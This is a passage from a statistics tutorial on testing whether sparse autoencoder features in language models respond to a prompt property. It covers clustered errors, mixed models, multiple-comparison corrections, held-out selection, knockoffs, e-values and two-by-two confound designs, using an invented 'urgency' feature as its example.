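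The clustered standard error sums the deviations from the mean within each group before squaring. If deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, their sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one. When all the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as a single observation.

For the four templates, the ordinary standard error of the average score is about 0.13 and the clustered one is about 0.25. The average of 0.65 is therefore 2.6 clustered standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.009 on a bell curve. This is too small, and far below the 0.11 from the t-test on the averages. With few groups, the clustered formula tends to underestimate the standard error, and the bell curve ignores the uncertainty in that estimate.

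Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 groups. They report that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give 5% false positives gives 8% to 12%. Bowyer and colleagues also find that intervals based on clustered standard errors fail in small evaluations. Their alternative is a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, which varies around an overall rate. The model estimates the amount of variation partly from the data.

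### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier. In many experiments on language, a group of people respond to the same list of words. Researchers treated the people as a sample from a larger population but treated the words as a fixed effect, as if they were the only words of interest.

Herbert Clark (1973) argued in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* that the words in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Suppose an experiment compares ten nouns with ten verbs, and the verbs happen to be unusually hard to read. Every participant will respond to them slowly, and recruiting more participants will only make the wrong conclusion about verbs look more certain. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace the idea to earlier work by Coleman in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, and add that there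 are too many possible words and sentences for any experiment to cover.

The argument applies even more strongly to a test of one feature, where the prompts are the only sample. If the researcher treats them as fixed, her p-value doesn't apply to any larger population.

Clark's solution used two analyses. One averages over words and tests the difference across participants, giving a statistic called $F_1$. The other averages over participants and tests it across words, giving $F_2$. A combined statistic, min $F'$, is

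$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2},$$

which is always smaller than either. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that the separate tests could exceed the intended false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. They also found that min $F'$ was too cautious when the words varied little.

Some psychologists thought the correction was often unnecessary. Schuurman (2011) summarizes Raaijmakers's reply that carefully matching the words, or rotating them between conditions, greatly reduces the bias, so $F_1$ is enough. Matched pairs have a similar benefit, since each document appears in both versions. But matching can't remove differences in how strongly urgency affects each document or template.

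### Mixed models

Mixed models have largely taken over from Clark's calculation, because they can handle several kinds of grouping at once. For the urgency feature's activation on a prompt from template $t$, a simple one is

$$y = \alpha + a_t + (\beta + b_t)\,u + e.$$

Here $u$ is 1 for an urgent prompt and 0 for a plain one. The average activation on plain prompts is $\alpha$, and the average effect of urgency, which the researcher wants to test, is $\beta$. Each template's baseline differs from $\alpha$ by $a_t$, and its effect of urgency differs from $\beta$ by $b_t$. The remaining variation is $e$. Because the templates are a sample, the model treats $a_t$ and $b_t$ as random draws, usually from normal distributions, and estimates how much each varies across templates.

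Leaving out $b_t$ is a common and serious mistake. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) explains it with an invented trial of two cat-food recipes. Over 28 days, an expert records 56 meals, and the cats eat an average of 92.9 grams of one recipe and 107.2 grams of the other. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.09, but the meals came from only seven cats. Some cats eat more of everything ($a_t$), and some prefer one recipe ($b_t$). If a model includes only $a_t$, the preferences of these seven cats can look like a preference shared by cats in general. In the paper's simulations, such models could have extremely high false-positive rates.

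Researchers disagree about how complex the model should be. Baayen and colleagues fitted one to 18 invented response times from three people. The average effect was 19 milliseconds, but the individual effects were about 8, 32 and 18. The software recovered the average well, but it also estimated a correlation of exactly −1 between people's baselines and their effects, a sign that the model was too complex for the data. They simplified the model, and they use the data to decide which random effects to include. Barr and colleagues argue that a model used to test a hypothesis chosen in advance should include every random effect justified by the design, because using the data to choose them can raise the false-positive rate and usually gains little power. Their position suits the urgency test, where the researcher knows beforehand that templates may differ in their response to urgency.

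In simple designs, a researcher may not need a mixed model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that paired tests are an exact special case of a mixed model, and that clustered estimators are another under an added assumption. If each template has the same number of pairs, averaging by template tests the same effect and is easier to explain.

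A mixed model becomes more useful when the groups overlap or have very different sizes. If the researcher puts the same five documents into all four templates, each prompt shares its template with four others and its document with three. Averaging by template accounts only for the shared templates. A model with random effects for both template and document can account for both, but four templates and five documents are too few to estimate well how much responses vary across either.

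## Testing thousands of features at once

Even if the 20 pairs are fully independent, the p-value of 0.001 is valid only if the researcher tested a single feature that she had chosen beforehand, for example by reading the text on which it is most active. If she instead ran the pairs through the whole dictionary and picked the feature with the smallest p-value, a p-value of 0.001 is weak evidence.

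The exact p-value is 32/32,768. Suppose that no feature responds to urgency and that the p-values are well calibrated, so that each has a 32-in-32,768 chance of being this small. The expected number of features that do as well as hers is then

$$16{,}384 \times \frac{32}{32{,}768} = 16.$$

The true number is smaller because most features don't fire on most prompts, and a feature that never fires has a p-value of 1. To reach 0.001 in the exact McNemar test, a feature needs at least 11 disagreeing pairs, so it has to fire on at least 11 prompts. If each prompt has ten counted tokens, with about 15 features active on each token, then at most about 150 features fire on a prompt. That makes at most about 6,000 firings over the 40 prompts, enough for about 545 features to fire on 11 prompts each. The expected number of features that reach 0.001 by chance is therefore at most about $545 \times 0.001$,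 or 0.5, so the probability that some unresponsive feature would match her result could still be as high as one half.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the best-known case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions shown, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some of the main directions in which the model's internal states varied across 300 film-review sentences correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05). According to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a correction. But a classifier trained on the random model's states also predicted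 sentiment better than guessing, and correcting for the number of tests wouldn't remove that result, because even an untrained network's states carry information about the words.

### A stricter threshold for every feature

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{16{,}384} \approx 0.000003.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of features tested, here 16,384. The probability of at least one false positive, called the familywise error rate, is then at most 0.05, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. This bound holds however closely the features are related. Without the correction, 16,384 well-calibrated tests at 0.05 would give about 819 false positives if no feature responded.

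The example's p-value is 320 times this threshold. The exact test can't produce a p-value low enough to pass with fewer than 20 disagreeing pairs, so in a study of 20 pairs, a feature would pass only if every pair disagreed in the same direction.

To plan a larger study, the researcher can use the earlier power formula and replace 1.96 with 4.67, the number of standard errors that corresponds to the new threshold. For true firing rates of 60% and 20%,

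$$n = \left(\frac{4.67\sqrt{0.56} + 0.84\sqrt{0.40}}{0.40}\right)^2 \approx 101.$$

About 100 pairs therefore give 80% power, compared with 25 for a single feature. The threshold is 16,384 times as strict, but the number of pairs only quadruples, because the probability of a deviation arising by chance falls very quickly as the deviation grows. For a dictionary of 34 million features, the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, the formula gives about 160 pairs.

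She can also reduce the number of tests by leaving out features with too few disagreeing pairs. This is valid because swapping the labels in a pair doesn't change whether the two prompts disagree, so the number of disagreeing pairs gives no information about the direction of the effect. If she decides in advance to test only features with at least 11 disagreeing pairs, and 545 qualify, the threshold rises to about 0.00009. A feature with 15 disagreeing pairs that all favored urgency would pass, with a p-value of 0.00006, but the example's split of 14 to 1 still wouldn't. Leaving out features because their p-values are large would invalidate the correction.

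Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer features. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, applied it to 24,576 features of GPT-2. They gave the model 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary", and tested whether each feature's activations differed between the 239 sentences the model got right and the 61 it got wrong. After Holm's correction, 146 features passed.

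Much of the list of 146 features apparently reflects a single phrase, "the keys", rather than separate discoveries. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned it, and when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed those prompts, only 5 features passed. Part of the drop comes from lower power, since only 19 failures remained. The ranking was also unstable. When they regenerated the prompts with four other random seeds, the feature with the largest original effect never came first. A correction limits false positives due to luck, but it doesn't show what the significant features have in common or make the top feature a dependable choice.

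### Accepting a known share of false positives

A researcher who wants a list of candidate features may not need to avoid every false positive. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. They count this share as zero when no result is declared significant.

Their procedure orders the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with $0.05 \times i/m$, for a false discovery rate of 5%. It finds the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its limit, then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. Here are ten p-values, as if from tests of ten features:

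| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.035 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.040 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.050 | No |

Eight features pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit and passes every feature up to that rank. If the fourth p-value had been 0.0201, it would have exceeded its own limit, but the feature would still have passed because the eighth p-value is within its limit. Bonferroni applies the top row's limit, 0.005, to all ten features, and only three pass.

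The limits come from estimating how many false positives a cutoff lets through. With ten tests and a cutoff of 0.0344, chance produces at most $10 \times 0.0344 = 0.344$ false positives on average. Eight results are significant at that cutoff, so an estimated $0.344/8$, or 4.3%, of them are false. A cutoff of 0.0459 would add a ninth result but raise the estimate to $0.459/9$, or 5.1%, which is too high.

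These ten p-values are the smallest of 15 in an example that Benjamini and Hochberg took from a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. With all 15, the limits are tighter, and only four results pass instead of eight. Three still pass under Bonferroni. Dropping the five tests with the largest p-values would double the number of discoveries, so a researcher who scans a dictionary has to include the features that showed no effect when counting tests.

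The procedure also makes each feature's result depend on the others. At a 5% false discovery rate among 16,384 features, the example feature's p-value of about 0.001 would pass only if at least 320 features had p-values no larger than that. It might pass if the dictionary contained hundreds of features that responded clearly to urgency, but it would not if there were only three.

A 5% false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so a single list of 100 features might contain no false positives or 15. If no feature responds to the property, every discovery is false, and the procedure limits the probability of making any discovery to 5%.

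Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but features tested on the same prompts are not independent, and many dictionaries contain several features for similar concepts. A stricter version of the procedure works for any relationship between the tests, but it divides the 5% by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$. For 16,384 features that sum is about 10.3, which cancels much of the gain over Bonferroni.

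Benjamini and Hochberg recommend controlling the false discovery rate for screening, where a second study will test the candidates and too many false leads would waste effort. Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm's method, which is stricter, because a person would interpret each significant feature and they wanted fewer errors at that stage. A few false candidates do little harm if every candidate will be tested again, but a researcher who plans to publish an explanation of each feature without further testing needs the stricter method.

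### Shuffling the labels for all features together

A Bonferroni correction counts each of the 16,384 features as a separate chance for a false positive, even if many are near-copies of each other. The shuffled-maximum method instead measures how large the dictionary's best result tends to be by chance. The researcher picks some pairs at random and swaps their "urgent" and "plain" labels, making the same swaps for every feature. She then calculates each feature's result and records only the largest. Repeating this many times gives her a list of the largest results that occur when the labels mean nothing. A feature's corrected p-value is the fraction of values in this list that are at least as large as its real result, with the real labeling counted as one of the shuffles.

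*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* applies the method to brain scans and explains why the method controls the familywise error rate. A set of tests contains a false positive only if its largest result exceeds the threshold, so a threshold that the shuffled maximum exceeds 5% of the time keeps that rate at 5%. Shuffling whole scans, or here whole prompts, also preserves the relationships between the tests.

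A small invented example has six pairs and four features. A plus means that only the urgent prompt makes the feature fire, and a minus that only the plain one does:

| Feature | Results in the six pairs |
|---|---|
| A | + + + + + + |
| B | + + + + + + |
| C | + − + − + − |
| D | Never fires |

Feature A has a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03, on its own. Bonferroni multiplies this by four, the number of features, giving 0.125. Of the 64 ways to swap the labels, two give A six results with the same sign, and the same two do so for B, which is a copy of A. Two others do so for C, and none do for D, which is silent. B and D therefore add no cases, so the best result is as extreme as A's in 4 of the 64, and the corrected p-value is 0.06.

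The results have to be on a comparable scale. If the researcher uses raw differences in activation, one feature with activations in the hundreds could produce the largest result in every shuffle and hide effects in all the other features. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes putting the tests on the same scale by recording the smallest p-value instead of the largest result. The paper notes a difficulty with this method, which is that such p-values can take only certain values. If the pairs share templates, she also has to swap whole templates, as with a single feature.

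The method needs far fewer shuffles than a separate permutation test for each feature. With 999 shuffles, the corrected p-value can be as low as 0.001. A feature's own permutation test would need at least 327,679 shuffles to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging* tested the approach on real data with no true effect. The study repeatedly divided normal mice into two random groups and compared their brain activity pixel by pixel, so any significant difference was a false positive. A method based on Gaussian formulas produced false positives in 62% of comparisons instead of the intended 5%. A version that used the t distribution could achieve 5%, and shuffling never exceeded it. A researcher can run the same check on a dictionary by repeatedly dividing plain prompts into two random groups and counting how often her whole procedure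 finds a feature that seems to respond to the division.

### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warn against using the same data both to select something and to analyze it, which they call circular analysis or "double dipping". A researcher makes this error if she searches the whole dictionary, picks the best feature, and reports its results as if she had never looked at the others. The corrections above avoid it by counting every feature in the search.

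Suppose 1,000 features each have ten disagreeing pairs, and none responds to urgency. The chance that all ten pairs favor the urgent prompt is 1 in 1,024, so about one feature will have a perfect record and about 11 will have at least nine out of ten. If the researcher picks the feature with the perfect record and tests it on ten new disagreeing pairs, on average only five will favor the urgent prompt.

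Selection also exaggerates real effects. A feature that ranks first among thousands usually does so partly by chance, so the measured difference tends to shrink on new prompts. Correcting the p-value doesn't remove this bias from the estimate. A researcher who found a feature by searching should therefore estimate its sensitivity and false-firing rate on other prompts, even if it stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction.

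The distortion can spread to a comparison that wasn't used for the selection. In a simulation from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, the experimenter chose a brain region because it responded more to condition A than to condition D. The region's true responses to A and B were equal, but in the same data the difference between them appeared significant (p < 0.01). The selection had favored places where noise raised the response to A, and that noise affected every comparison with A. In independent data, the distortion disappeared. A researcher who selects a feature by comparing "urgently" with no adverb will have the same problem if she reuses the "urgently" prompts to compare "urgently" with "also".

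*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a subtler case, in which neurons show no overall change after a manipulation, so the experimenters sort them by their activity before it. Activity then appears to have risen in the neurons that began low and fallen in those that began high. Noise alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron measured at an unusually low moment will probably be higher the next time. Sorting features by how often they fire on one set of plain prompts, and then comparing those counts with their counts on the urgent prompts, risks the same mistake.

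The simplest cure is to choose on one set of prompts and test on another. The researcher can search the first set in any way she likes, including by eye. She then fixes the feature, the label, the threshold and the test, and runs the held-out prompts once. Only the features she carries forward count as tests:

| Plan | Significance level | Pairs for 80% power at 60% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 16,384 features | 0.000003 | 101 |
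| Test ten features chosen on other prompts | 0.005 | 43 |
| Test one feature chosen on other prompts | 0.05 | 25 |

The search needs its own pairs in addition to the held-out ones, and a responsive feature may miss the top ten if the first set is small. But the held-out result is easy to understand, needs no assumption about how the features are related, and gives an estimate that the search hasn't inflated. The held-out prompts should use new documents and templates, since paraphrases of prompts from the first set could repeat some of the chance effects that made the feature look responsive. If the feature fails and the researcher picks another, the held-out set has become part of the search, and she needs new prompts or a correction for the extra test.

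In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) guarded against chance findings in two ways. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task when selecting features on 7,063 prompts, and they made all later measurements on 1,755 other prompts.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) split its data into 60% for training the autoencoders, 20% for assigning concepts to features, and 20% for testing whether removing a feature affected the model's predictions for its concept. For each of four model layers, the study chose the 150 features most strongly associated with a concept. It notes that these features were bound to pass a test of association, so passing one would show nothing further about them. Instead of correcting the removal test for the number of features, the study also ran it on matched control features. About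 2 of 405 controls passed, compared with 45% of the selected features, so luck can explain only a small part of the difference.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked features by effect size and used the top 100 to predict whether the model would fail. They repeatedly trained a classifier on four-fifths of the prompts and tested it on the rest. The top 100 was a fixed list, apparently ranked on all 300 prompts, so the test prompts had influenced which features were chosen, which can inflate the test score. The bias is probably small, because the top 100 features gave an ROC area of 0.927, while a classifier using all 24,576 features, which involved no selection, gave 0.933.

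### Knockoffs: a decoy for each feature

Model-X knockoffs control the false discovery rate by giving each feature an artificial competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The steps were:

1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768.
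2. Create a decoy, called a knockoff, for each of the 512 by mixing the real activations with random numbers. The mixture gives the decoys the same pattern of correlations as the real features, and it doesn't use the sentiment labels.
3. Train a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, real and decoy, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. Subtract the size of each decoy's weight from the size of the real feature's weight to get a score, $W$.

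For the method to work, swapping any real feature with its decoy must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier then has no way to tell it from its decoy, and $W$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest cutoff $t$ at which

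$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W \ge t} \le 0.1.$$

Enkhbayar's cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. This imbalance is the main evidence that the list contains real associations.

Enkhbayar also reports that the scores of the selected and rejected features differ by a Cohen's d of 1.79, and takes this as support for the method. This figure is less informative because the features were sorted by those same scores, so the two groups had to differ. If the scores had been normally distributed noise, separating the top quarter from the rest would have given a d of about 2.7 by the same formula.

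Enkhbayar also concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 25% is an estimate that may include some false positives, but the result doesn't show that the other 75% carry no such information, because a feature can miss the cutoff for lack of statistical power. In the standard theory of knockoffs, a feature also counts as null if it adds no information beyond what the *other* features provide. Two identical sentiment features would therefore both be null, even though each would respond to sentiment on its own. The urgency test differs because it considers each feature separately.

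The weakest part of the construction is the Gaussian model used to generate the decoys. It matches the features' averages and correlations but assumes that activations follow a multidimensional bell curve, whereas real activations are never negative and often exactly zero. One of Enkhbayar's ten highest-scoring features is active on only 5% of the sentences, but its decoy would take a continuous range of values, some of them negative. The feature and its decoy are therefore not interchangeable, so the 10% guarantee doesn't strictly apply, and the actual error rate could be higher or lower. One could measure it by keeping the real activations, inventing labels that depend on a few known features, and counting how many other features the method selects.

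The initial filter ignores sentiment, so it doesn't favor false positives, but it removes more than 98% of the dictionary. A feature that responds strongly to a rare expression of disappointment would have a low average activation and never enter the test. Enkhbayar acknowledges this limit and explains that the method needs more sentences than features to estimate the correlations.

The decoys are also random, so a new set would change the scores and probably the list. Enkhbayar ran the procedure with a single seed. Repeating it with, say, 20 seeds would show which of the 129 features appear every time.

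### E-values: stopping at any time

The tests described so far require the researcher to fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until the p-value is small enough raises the false-positive rate. E-values let her check the result after every pair without raising that rate.

An e-value is a number that is never negative and, if the null hypothesis is true, averages at most 1. It can then reach 20 with a probability of at most 1/20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1. One way to build an e-value is to imagine a bet. The researcher starts with 1 and, before each disagreeing pair, stakes half of what she has on the urgent prompt. If only the urgent prompt makes the feature fire, her total grows by a factor of 1.5. If only the plain one does, it shrinks by a factor of 0.5. Under the null hypothesis the two outcomes are equally likely, and the average factor is

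$$\frac{1.5 + 0.5}{2} = 1,$$

so she can't expect to gain. For the example's 14 disagreeing pairs against 1, the total is

$$1.5^{14} \times 0.5 \approx 146.$$

The probability that the total *ever* reaches 20, however many pairs she adds, is also at most 5%. She can therefore stop as soon as it does, or continue if the result is still unclear. However, the bet can need more pairs than a test planned for a fixed number of them. If every disagreeing pair favors urgency, the bet needs eight of them to reach 20, while a one-sided exact test with a fixed number of pairs needs five to reach 0.05.

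For many features, the e-BH procedure is the counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg. With $m$ features and a false discovery rate of 5%, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th largest e-value is at least

$$\frac{m}{0.05\,k},$$

and selects the top $k$ features. The guarantee holds for any relationship between the features. In a dictionary of 16,384, a feature that passed alone would need an e-value of 327,680. With the bet above, that takes 32 disagreeing pairs in a row, compared with 20 for the exact test with Bonferroni. If 100 features passed together, an e-value of about 3,300 would be enough for each.

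*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) used e-BH with a different null hypothesis. Its e-values came from paired ablations, which compare the model's output with and without a feature's contribution, so they test whether the output depends on the feature, not whether the feature responds to a property of the prompt. On an artificial task with known answers, the method selected no false features in ten runs. On GPT-2, with the same kind of sentence-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used, it selected 6 of 89 candidates at a false discovery rate of 5%, which required the sixth largest e-value to be at least $89/(0.05 \times 6)$, or about 297. Five of the six selected features already had published interpretations that fit the task.

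Gaussian knockoffs selected none of the 89 on the same data. This doesn't establish that e-values are more sensitive, because knockoffs select features that help predict a label, while Khera's test detects features whose removal changes the output, and a feature can do one without the other. The result may also be due to the 1 in the numerator of Enkhbayar's formula, which means that a false discovery rate of 5% requires at least 20 selected features, because $1/20 = 0.05$. If Khera's comparison used that formula at that level, knockoffs could not have selected six features, only none or at least 20.

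*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) extends the same idea from tests to estimates. It notes that researchers who study model internals watch results as they arrive, change their test sets and look for counterexamples, and it proposes confidence sequences for this kind of work. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value, so a researcher can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

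With these methods, a researcher can safely add prompts after seeing results, but she still has to place each bet before seeing the pair it concerns. If she searched 16,384 features on her first 20 pairs and then continued with the best one, she would have to either restart its total at 1 and count only the new pairs, or hold it to the e-BH limit for the whole dictionary.

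## Finding which property of the prompt is responsible

If the feature passes every test so far, the researcher knows only that it responds to some difference between her two sets of prompts. That difference could be urgency or the word "urgently", which appears in all her urgent prompts and none of the plain ones. The word is a confound, meaning a difference between the two sets, other than the property itself, that could make the feature fire.

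A feature that never fires on the wrong prompts can still be responding to a property other than the one being tested. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) looked for features of a Gemma 3 model that singled out one class of statement among 85 philosophical prompts. One feature fired on 9% of the paradoxes and on nothing else, but that is only a handful of prompts, and they may share a phrase. The author warns that a few surface patterns can produce such high specificity, and calls the features "correlational candidates".

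### What an edit changes

A matched pair of prompts shows the effect of everything the edit changed. In the contract request, the edit added a word and changed the tone as well as the urgency.

Editing a prompt to remove one property can also change others. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a detector that uses features to predict whether an AI wrote a text. It measured a feature's contribution both by setting its activation to zero and by having Google's Gemini model rewrite the text to remove the pattern described in the feature's label. For one feature, tested on 952 documents, setting the activation to zero changed the detector's score by 0.027 on average, while rewriting the text changed it by 0.344, about 13 times as much. The rewrites probably altered many other features.

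Control edits such as adding "also" can't separate urgency from the word "urgently". That requires prompts in which one occurs without the other.

### A two-by-two design

The researcher writes 100 new prompts, 25 of each of these kinds:

- **Urgent, with the word:** "I urgently need someone to check this contract"
- **Urgent, without the word:** "My flight leaves in an hour, and someone has to check this contract first"
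- **Calm, with the word:** "There's no rush, but could someone check the scene where the nurse urgently calls a doctor?"
- **Calm, without the word:** "Could someone check this contract when they have a free afternoon?"

In the third prompt, "there's no rush" has to come before "urgently", because later words can't affect the model's state at "urgently". If the reassurance came at the end, even a feature for real urgency might fire on that word.

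The invented results are:

| | With "urgently" | Without "urgently" | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent** | 21 of 25 (84%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| **Calm** | 19 of 25 (76%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| **Both rows** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 47 of 100 |

The word raises the firing rate from 14% to 80%, or 66 percentage points. Urgency raises it from 42% to 52%, or 10 points.

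The original pairs could not have shown this because they covered only the top-left and bottom-right cells. Those cells differ by $84 - 8 = 76$ points, the sum of the two effects, $66 + 10$. The total would have been the same if the word had an effect of 10 points and urgency had an effect of 66.

To test urgency while holding the word "urgently" constant, she shuffles the "urgent" and "calm" labels among the 50 prompts that contain the word, and separately among the 50 that don't. The p-value is about 0.29, while the equivalent test for the word gives a p-value below one in a billion. Urgency may still have an effect, because the 95% interval for it runs from about −5 to 25 points. She would need roughly 110 prompts per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points.

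The researcher should look at the firing rate for all four combinations of word and urgency before averaging them. Here the word raises the rate by 64 percentage points in urgent requests and 68 in calm ones, so its effect hardly depends on urgency. If the feature had instead fired on 21 of the 25 urgent prompts with the word and on 2 of the 25 prompts in each other group, the averages would show an effect of 38 points each for the word and urgency, although neither has any effect without the other.

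The design separates only the two explanations she thought of. She could add a third factor to test whether any adverb would have the same effect, but each new two-level factor doubles the number of cells.

### Inserting words into unrelated text

For some properties, it is harder to guess which words might be activating the feature instead. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step answers with other text and keeping the features whose activations differ most. But step-by-step answers also contain more words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues used the data to identify the suspect words for each feature, then inserted them into text without reasoning.

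They did this in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a method of ranking features. The reasoning texts were either solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions, and the comparison texts came from a large web collection. They drew 1,000 texts from each source and cut each to 64 tokens.

Ma and colleagues counted a feature as a candidate only if it differed between reasoning and other text by a Cohen's d of at least 0.3, with an ROC area of at least 0.6 and a Mann–Whitney p-value of at most 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction. They then took the 100 features with the largest d, except in two configurations, where they ranked by ROC area or by the ratio of firing rates. The candidates had therefore already passed the kind of tests that earlier sections recommend.

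In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. A feature that responds strongly to reasoning in general should appear in both lists. Many candidates therefore probably reflect the subject or style of one collection rather than reasoning.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active, on average, in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages of web text and compared the feature's maximum activation with its maximum on 500 passages without the insertion. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, or inserting a sequence of three. Each feature's class depended on whichever method had the largest effect:

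| Class | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

Across all 22 configurations, between 43% and 96% of candidates fell into one of the first three classes. The abstract gives this range as 45% to 90%, but those figures fit only the 14 configurations in the main text.

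These figures include features on which the inserted tokens have only a small effect, so they overstate the share that the tokens switch on. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random passage with the tokens had a higher activation than a random passage without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tokens had no effect. The top two classes alone account for 29% to 75% of features in the main configurations and 8% to 20% in two older Gemma 2 models.

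Means can also overstate the effect. In layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, the median activation of candidates was 26 on ordinary passages, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning text, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap for a typical candidate. The mean activations were 417, 550 and 558, which would put the closure at almost the whole gap, but a few features with very large activations dominate these means.

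### How well the statistics hold up

Ma and colleagues used a t-test for independent samples, but their data are paired because each passage with inserted tokens has an original version. This probably made their test less sensitive, so it doesn't explain why so many features passed. With 500 passages in each condition, a d of 0.2 gives a $t$ of about 3.2. If activations on the two versions of a passage had a correlation of 0.8, a paired test would give a $t$ of about 7.

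The classes depend entirely on effect size. At this sample size, a d of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.002, so every feature that reaches one of the d thresholds also meets the p-value requirement.

Keeping the strongest of eight methods favors lucky results, but with 500 passages per condition, a d of 0.2 is unlikely to arise by chance. If insertion had no effect on a feature, a single method would reach that value with a probability of about 0.0008, so the probability that at least one of eight would do so is at most 0.6%. Selecting the strongest method can still move a feature from one class into the next. To prevent that, a researcher could choose the method using half of the passages and measure its effect on the other half.

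A more serious weakness is that the procedure doesn't test neutral words for comparison. Any three stray tokens disrupt a passage, and some features may respond to the disruption. A researcher repeating the experiment should also insert tokens that are equally common but don't activate the feature in reasoning text, using the same eight methods and again keeping the strongest result. The difference between the two results would then measure the effect of the chosen words.

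The position of the inserted tokens also matters. In the one configuration that Ma and colleagues broke down by insertion method, putting the tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. The model processes those tokens before any of the web text, so the text can't influence the feature's activation on them. Activation there shows that the feature fires on the words without a reasoning context, but not that it would keep firing on them in the middle of an unrelated text. Scattering the tokens through the passage tests that more directly.

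### Counterexamples and paraphrases

In the main configurations, 10% to 55% of candidates were context-dependent, meaning that no insertion had much effect. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of these in each configuration with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. The model received a feature's top tokens and some passages on which it was strongly active, and proposed what the feature responded to. It then wrote two kinds of text:

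- Counterexamples contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning. One counted as valid if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases kept the reasoning of the passages with the highest activations but changed the wording. One counted as valid if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid texts of each. It then made the final judgment on the feature.

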